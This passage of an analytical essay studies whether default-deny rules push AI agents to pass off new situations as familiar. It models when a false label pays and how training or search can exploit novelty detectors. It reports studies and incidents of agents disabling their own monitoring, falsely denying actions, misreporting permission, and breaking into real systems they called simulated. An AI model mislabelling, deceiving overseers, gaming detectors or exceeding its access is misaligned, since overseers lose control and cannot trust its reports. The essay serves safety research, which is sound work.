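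Default-deny has few drawbacks when the work is repetitive, the agent can check its permissions against a list, and waiting does no harm. The task with the .lgx files meets these conditions. The files can stay where they are, and the agent can finish the rest of the drive before the manager replies. The robotaxis at dark junctions were in nearly the opposite position, because many of them met the problem at the same time, they were standing in traffic, and help was slow to arrive.

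Defenders of default-deny can point out that permissions can change. Suppose an office has 50 kinds of unlisted file and the agent meets each kind 20 times. The manager answers 1,000 questions if the agent asks every time, but only 50 if each answer becomes a rule, in which case the agent stops less often over time. A company can therefore start with strict rules, accept frequent interruptions for a while, and relax the rules where the record supports it.

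Waymo followed roughly this course. It says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it began its service, and relaxed them after the power cut. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, without incident according to the company. If those crossings were independent and typical of future ones, the chance of an incident at the next is probably below about 1 in 2,300, by the same calculation that showed 299 harmless deletions were needed to get below 1%. But remote workers had confirmed some of the crossings, so they are weaker evidence of how the cars would behave on their own.

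Experience also helps most with situations that recur, and a rule for power cuts doesn't cover floods. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and that the mayor asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November, robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and held up traffic until the company paused its service.

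Permissions may also need to shrink. The same month, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The company said the order followed recent encounters with construction zones. An office that turns each of the manager's answers into a standing permission would also need a way to withdraw one. For example, a new payroll program might start reading files that the agent has been deleting safely for a year.

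## Whether default-deny makes agents pass off the new as familiar

Under default-deny, an agent must stop when it meets an unprecedented situation, which delays the job and sometimes ends it. The agent can avoid this by labeling the situation familiar, so anything that rewards it for making progress also rewards it for using that label. An agent that responded to this reward would go ahead in the situations where default-deny is meant to stop it, and its log would look ordinary.

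An agent can pass off a new situation as familiar only if it chooses or can influence how the situation is labelled. An allowlist of file hashes avoids most of the problem, because an agent can't change a file's hash by calling the file temporary. A default that relies on the agent to say when something is new has no such protection.

### When a false label pays

Suppose the office agent must stop for any file it can't identify. If it labels the .lgx files temporary, it can delete them and finish the job, which earns it G. With probability q, someone discovers the false label, and the agent loses P instead. An honest report that the files are new earns r. Mislabelling pays when

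(1 − q)G − qP > r,

which is the same as q < (G − r) / (G + P).

With G = 1 and P = 4, an agent that gets no credit for an honest report does better by mislabelling if the chance of discovery is below 20%. If an honest report gets a credit of 0.5, the agent does better by mislabelling only if that chance is below 10%. The table shows how much credit an honest report needs to remove the advantage of mislabelling.

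| Chance of discovery (q) | Credit needed for an honest report (r) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0 |

Heavier penalties are a poor substitute when discovery is rare. At q = 1% and r = 0, the penalty would have to be 99 times the gain.

Default-deny creates the incentive to mislabel by keeping r low. Default-allow would remove that incentive but wouldn't protect the files, because the agent could honestly call them new and still delete them.

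An agent can learn to pass off the new as familiar without intending to. Suppose an agent early in training mistakes .lgx files for temporary files in one run in ten. It finishes those runs and earns a reward, but in the other nine it stops and earns nothing. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. If each round of training doubled the odds of the false label, it would appear in 78% of runs after five rounds and 99% after ten, even though the agent had never considered whether it might be caught.

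An agent that deletes the .lgx files against the rules isn't necessarily responding to this incentive. There are at least three explanations:

- **Honest error:** the files look temporary to the agent, and it would call them temporary even if nothing depended on the label.
- **Persistence:** the agent recognises that the files are new, or that it lacks permission, and deletes them anyway.
- **Motivated mislabelling:** the agent calls the files temporary because that label lets it continue. If both labels had let it continue, it would have called them new.

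"Motivated" here means only that the label depends on its consequences. Honest errors occur under any default, so they are not a reason to reject default-deny in particular.

### Searching for a detector's mistakes

A learner can exploit a novelty detector without saying anything about novelty. A pessimistic offline learner loses reward for actions that its detector rates as unfamiliar, so it does best with an action that has a high predicted reward and that the detector wrongly rates as familiar.

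Suppose all the most profitable plans are novel, and the detector misses 5% of novel plans. A learner that considers one such plan has a 5% chance that the detector misses it. If the misses are independent, a learner that searches 20 plans has a 64% chance of finding at least one that the detector misses, and with 100 plans the chance is 99.4%. The detector's average miss rate is therefore a poor measure of how well it withstands a search.

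The result resembles motivated mislabelling, since the learner ends up with a plan partly because it was labelled familiar. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. MOReL's policies improved steadily in Kidambi and colleagues' tests, so any exploitation of its detector was too slight to spoil them. The risk should be greater when a detector's networks share blind spots and the learner searches more widely.

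### Tests that give no credit for stopping

Language models face a similar incentive in the tests that developers use to compare them. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the vast majority of these tests mark each answer as either right or wrong. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so a model maximises its score by never abstaining. In the notation above, P and r are both zero, so bluffing is the better choice unless discovery is certain.

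*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, guessing is the best strategy even if the model doesn't know which grader it will face. Of the popular leaderboard tests the paper reviews, only WildBench gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Many tests use language models as judges, and these sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which makes bluffing even safer.

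Subtracting points for wrong answers would change the best strategy. If a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 3, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% likely to be right.

SWE-bench, in which models fix faults in real software, is one of the tests with right-or-wrong marking. An agent that stops because it lacks permission for a repair gets the same score as one that tries and fails. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's "compliance bias" is this incentive applied to agents.

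This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but weaker evidence that agents act on it by mislabelling new situations as familiar. A model that guesses may simply be wrong. Liu and colleagues' tests also showed that agents stop fairly often despite the incentive.

### When training rarely sees the right response

Reinforcement learning can also teach an agent to treat a changed situation as the old one. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using small language models trained from scratch on nine million simple puzzle games. In one puzzle, a key normally opens a chest four times in five. Occasionally the lock has changed, and only a hammer works. A failed key produces the same message in both cases, so the player can't tell bad luck from a changed lock.

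If 5% of locks have changed, an ideal player would put the chance that a lock has changed at 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. The player should switch to the hammer after the second failure.

When the original games had often shown players switching tools, reinforcement learning improved the models' decisions. Their probability of picking the hammer after two failures rose from 56% to 77%. After one failure, when it was still too early to switch, it fell from 22% to 10%. But when the games showed the switch in at most one in 232 such decisions, the models didn't learn it in any of 90 training runs. Training even lowered their already small probability of picking the hammer by a quarter to a half, because they kept earning rewards with the key and hardly ever tried the hammer.

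The training method compares groups of attempts at the same puzzle, and a group helps the agent learn to switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. The agent learned to switch in one run in ten when the researchers expected 10 such groups over the whole run, in about half of the runs when they expected 35, and in nine in ten when they expected 80.

An office agent under default-deny may be worse off than these models, because the hammer at least opens the chest, while an honest stop completes nothing. If training rewards only finished jobs, the expected number of groups in which stopping succeeds is zero, however long training lasts.

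The puzzle contains no ban and does not require the models to label the situation, so it shows how training can entrench an honest error. Models that saw switching succeed often enough also became better at responding to change, which is evidence that reinforcement learning does not always make agents cling to the familiar.

### A new protocol made to look old

People respond to this kind of incentive too. In 2017, browser makers were testing TLS 1.3, a new version of the protocol that keeps web browsing confidential. Offices and mobile networks often have equipment that inspects such traffic, and some of it broke connections that used the new version. *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues* (Rescorla, 2017) reported extra failures of about 1.5% in Firefox and 3.4% in Chrome, although Facebook saw very few.

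Browser makers could have had browsers retry with the older TLS 1.2 whenever a connection failed. But when they had done this with earlier versions, attackers could force users back to an old version with a serious flaw, as Sullivan explains in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*. So the engineers made TLS 1.3 connections look more like TLS 1.2. Rescorla called the changes "basically superficial", since they did not affect the cryptography.

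Making TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2 reduced connection failures. *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* (Rescorla, 2017) describes a Firefox test with about 160,000 users, in which 1.58% failed to connect with TLS 1.2, 2.91% with undisguised TLS 1.3, and 1.63% with the disguised version. The difference between 1.58% and 1.63% could easily be due to chance.

This relabelling was deliberate but hardly deceitful. The engineers discussed it on public mailing lists, and the browser and website at either end of a connection correctly identified the version they were using. Most network owners had not decided to forbid new protocols. Sullivan compares the problem to a hinge that rusts because nobody opens the door. Parts of TLS had stayed the same for so long that equipment makers assumed they would never change.

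The case does show that well-meaning people will make something new look familiar if a checkpoint blocks it for being unfamiliar and they have no practical way to get approval. This should concern the checkpoint's owner, because after the change, equipment that relied on those outward features could no longer use them to tell the versions apart.

The same rollout also involved an unintentional labelling error. Benjamin (2017) reports in *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome* that the web pages that control some Canon printers stopped working because TLS 1.3 used the number 40 for a new feature, while the printers' software already used it for an older one.

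### Agents that claimed permission

In October 2026, OpenAI described two incidents in which its agents weakened the systems that monitor them (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguard, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken it. One user had told the agent not to send messages during a search, and the agent later treated this as a reason to suppress security alerts. The other agent falsely told its user that it hadn't removed the monitoring.

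OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. The agents may have honestly misread their instructions, or they may have settled on a reading that let them finish. We can't tell which from two incidents, because nobody knows how the same agents would have read those instructions if their reading hadn't affected whether they could finish. The false denial is harder to explain as a misreading, but it came after the action, so it didn't help the agent get permission.

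Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, studied false reports more systematically. They built pairs of tasks that were identical except for one fact, such as a line in the rules, that determined whether the agent was authorised to take a critical action. After reading that fact, four openly available models took the unauthorised action in 2% to 13% of runs. The share of the reports that followed that were false was 5% and 7% for two of the models, and 46% and 71% for the other two.

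Some agents acted first and then asked for permission as if they hadn't. Their reports were false 70% of the time, compared with 8% after other violations. In a separate test, showing these agents a true log of their actions before they reported lowered the rate only from 80% to 71%, so forgetting can explain few of the false reports.

Fayyazi and colleagues also examined 894 actions by four older models in simulated customer service. The agents broke the rules in 227 of these actions, and before 26% of those 227 they told the customer something false that made the action look permitted. They did not do this before any of the 667 permitted actions.

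This pattern could come from honest error as well as from motivated mislabelling. An agent that misreads a booking date will state the wrong date and break the rule because of it. When an action is permitted, the agent can justify it truthfully, so false justifications should be rare in those cases whatever the agent's motives.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested how coding agents respond to obstacles. They took 100 real coding sessions and had another model continue each one towards a situation that might lead the agent to overreach, such as a protected file. Average overreach was low, at 1.38 to 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten continuations received the lowest score. When the researchers explicitly prohibited bypassing file protections, two of the three models stopped bypassing them completely,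 while Kimi K3 continued.

That is evidence that one model persisted and two obeyed. The study didn't have the agents label anything, so it can't show whether a ban changes how they describe a situation. Retries after a refusal, like those in Sapien's tests, are also persistence unless the agent changes how it describes what it is doing.

### Real systems that agents called simulated

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of incidents in which four of its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. They therefore had to decide whether the systems they found belonged to the exercise, and nobody had written rules for that situation.

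Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence by itself to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real system. Anthropic ran the same test on an unreleased research model, using evidence from the period when that model was investigating whether the internet was real.

| Model | Evidence it called real during the exercise | Evidence that separate copies called real |
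|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1% | 79% |
| Research model | 31% | 66% |

The difference probably overstates the bias because the copies didn't see the earlier context, including the instructions that gave the models a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. The copies also answered a direct question that Mythos 5 ignored in 27% of its steps during the exercise.

Other results are harder to explain as honest error. Anthropic paused the record of the exercise at different points and questioned Mythos 5. Shortly after the model had committed to a harmful plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged possible real-world effects. Fewer than 200 steps later, only about 15% did. It also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its operators wouldn't read them, compared with 13% otherwise. An honest belief about whether a system is real shouldn't depend on who will read the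 answer. But Anthropic describes this effect as modest, and its tools for examining the model's internal activity found only weak evidence that the model doubted its own statements.

The false label may not have caused the harmful actions. When the model was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence that the system was real raised the share of runs in which it said the system was real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of runs, as often as before, which is closer to persistence than to mislabelling. When told unambiguously that the system was real, the model dropped its original plan, but in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

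Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Adding evidence that the company was real made no difference, but adding a notice that access wasn't permitted reduced the share of runs in which it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced that share to zero. The model had hardly ever questioned whether it had permission, so carelessness explains its behaviour at least as well as a motive to mislabel the situation.

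An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to end its exercise when it could no longer reach its target, but the exit command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it broke into outside systems, which it described as part of the exercise. This fits the worry closely, since an agent that couldn't stop described those systems in a way that let it continue. But this is a single run, and the model might have described them the same way if the exit command had worked.

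Anthropic also looked for a cause in training. A classifier flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes across five models, and the rate didn't rise as training went on. If training had strongly rewarded false labels, the rate should have risen. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes from Mythos 5's training, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check something, which amounts to judging that q was low. Anthropic found no single root cause, and its newer models showed less of this bias.

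None of these exercises compared agents under default-deny with agents under another default, so they can't show that a ban causes mislabelling. In constructed scenarios, Anthropic has also seen a model mislabel a transcript to influence the outcome. That is good evidence that models can choose a label for its consequences, but the model wasn't trying to get permission to continue a job.

### Detectors that don't rely on the agent's account

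A separate detector can raise q, provided the agent doesn't influence its verdict. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which had persuaded it that the environment was simulated, and about 50% when it couldn't. These figures are shares of actions, not values of q, but they show how much reading the agent's explanation can weaken a detector.

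Fayyazi and colleagues instead used a detector based on the agent's internal activity. Just before an action, it flagged 84% to 98% of violations, but also 7% to 14% of authorised critical actions, depending on the model. Monitors that read text did about as well at that point. The internal signals had a clearer advantage over text monitors in predicting false reports when the researchers had pressured agents to keep permissions out of their written reasoning.

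Developers also have to decide whether to use the detector in training. If they reduce an agent's reward whenever the detector flags it, the agent may learn to avoid violations, or it may learn to commit the ones that the detector misses. The earlier arithmetic about searching 100 plans applies here too. Developers could tell which the agent had learned by keeping a second detector out of training, as long as the two detectors didn't miss the same violations.

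AI companies already run detectors outside their agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for its test environments that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI has a monitor that reviews an agent's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. Reviewing the whole sequence should help catch false labels, because a claim that looks plausible at step 200 may contradict what the agent wrote at step 50.

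### Credit for honest reports

Better detection raises q, while credit for honest reports raises r. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes training language models to reason about their uncertainty. One way to reward accurate statements of uncertainty is the Brier score, which gives

1 − (stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the situation turns out to be new and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the agent's evidence implies a 30% chance that a file is new. If it says 30%, it earns 0.79 on average. If it says 0%, it earns 0.70.

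Honesty is therefore the best strategy if the agent earns nothing else. But if saying 0% also lets it finish a job worth 1, the extra 0.09 for honesty is too small, and the Brier score would need about 11 times as much weight to outweigh that reward. Calculating the score also requires someone to find out eventually whether the file was new.

Too much credit for reporting novelty would encourage agents to pass off the familiar as new. If every such report earned 0.5, an agent with less than a 50% chance of finishing an ordinary job would do better to call it unprecedented and stop. Mythos 5 invented an excuse to give up in 18.6% of the training episodes flagged for biased reasoning. An office should therefore give credit only when a check confirms that the situation was new.

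The agent also has to make some honest reports before training can reward them. Suppose it honestly reports a new file in one attempt in 1,000, and training uses groups of 16 attempts. About 1.6% of the groups that involve a new file will contain an honest report. Half of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' runs learned at a threshold of 35 successful groups. Getting 35 groups with an honest report would take about 2,200 groups that involve a new file, or about 220,000 groups in all if only one task in 100 involves one. Their threshold comes from small models in a simple game, so the numbers for an office agent could be very different, but rare honest reports would still slow learning.

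Developers could make new situations more common in training. Sullivan describes a similar remedy for TLS called GREASE, in which browsers routinely send meaningless new values so that websites' servers must keep accepting values they don't recognise. An office could add harmless files of invented types to its agent's practice tasks. With such files in one task in ten, the agent would need about 22,000 groups instead of 220,000. The office would also know which files were new, so it could check every label.

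### An approved way to continue

An agent gets more reward for an honest report if it can continue afterwards, most simply by getting credit for the rest of the job. If the .lgx files are a tenth of the work and the agent gets full credit for the rest, r is 0.9. With G = 1 and P = 4, mislabelling then has a higher expected reward than honest reporting only if the chance of discovery is below 2%.

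The manager could also approve the deletion. If the agent expects approval 60% of the time, and waiting lowers its payoff by 0.1, an honest report has an expected payoff of 0.5. This holds only if the manager reads the request.

Anthropic replayed the research model's exercise with new instructions that let the model end the task without a penalty if a fault had made it impossible, as long as it gave a valid reason. In replays that started from the point where its target had disappeared, the model always ended the task within four turns. In replays that started later, when it was considering whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns 40% of the time.

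This is the most direct evidence that agents are more willing to stop when they lose less by stopping. But the new instructions also reminded the model that it could stop, and that reminder alone may have had an effect. The replays measured how often the model quit, not whether it labelled the evidence more honestly. The model quit less often at the later point, which suggests that it is better to offer agents the option early, before they have persuaded themselves to continue.

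Fayyazi and colleagues tested a way for an agent to continue working after their detector flagged an action. At the first flag, they adjusted the model's internal activity and had it choose again. At any later flag, the system asked an approver before the action could run. In replays that began just before a violation, this reduced violations by the Gemma-4 model from 70% to 9%, and the model still completed all of its authorised work. The approver in that test applied the rules correctly every time, but a busy manager will sometimes make mistakes.

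Some stops are designed to leave no way to continue. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers not to retry a blocked workflow automatically and says there is no general way to resume the conversation. That makes sense when a monitor flags possible misconduct. But an agent that honestly reports an unknown file type shouldn't be treated the same way, because it would then have little to lose by keeping quiet when the monitor might not notice.

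### Isolating the effect of a ban

To test whether default-deny causes mislabelling, researchers would need to vary only the ban. They could train two copies of one model on the same simulated office tasks, with the same reward for finished work. Both copies would have to label every file as familiar or new before acting on it. One copy would have to stop whenever it chose "new", while the other's labels would have no consequences.

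Afterwards, both copies would label another set of files that the researchers already knew to be new or familiar. The files could come in matched pairs, like Fayyazi and colleagues' tasks, with one fact determining whether each was new. If both copies called 20% of the new files familiar, those would be honest errors. If the copy trained under the ban instead called 45% of them familiar, the ban would account for the extra 25 percentage points. The researchers would separately count persistence, where an agent labels a file new and then tries to delete it anyway.

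A third copy would instead have to stop for one familiar kind of file. If it began calling those files new, that would be strong evidence that agents choose labels based on their consequences, since a general tendency to see everything as familiar couldn't explain it. The researchers should also ask each copy about the files when its answer has no consequences. If a copy answers correctly then but wrongly at work, it can still recognise new files. If it is wrong both times, it may have lost that ability in training, and asking it to be more honest wouldn't help.

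To have an 80% chance of detecting a small rise, from 20% to 25%, the researchers would need about 1,100 independent new files for each copy. They should also repeat the training several times, because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that identical settings could produce opposite results. They could then add, one at a time, an outside detector, credit for confirmed reports and an approved way to continue, to see which brought false labels back down to the rate without a ban.
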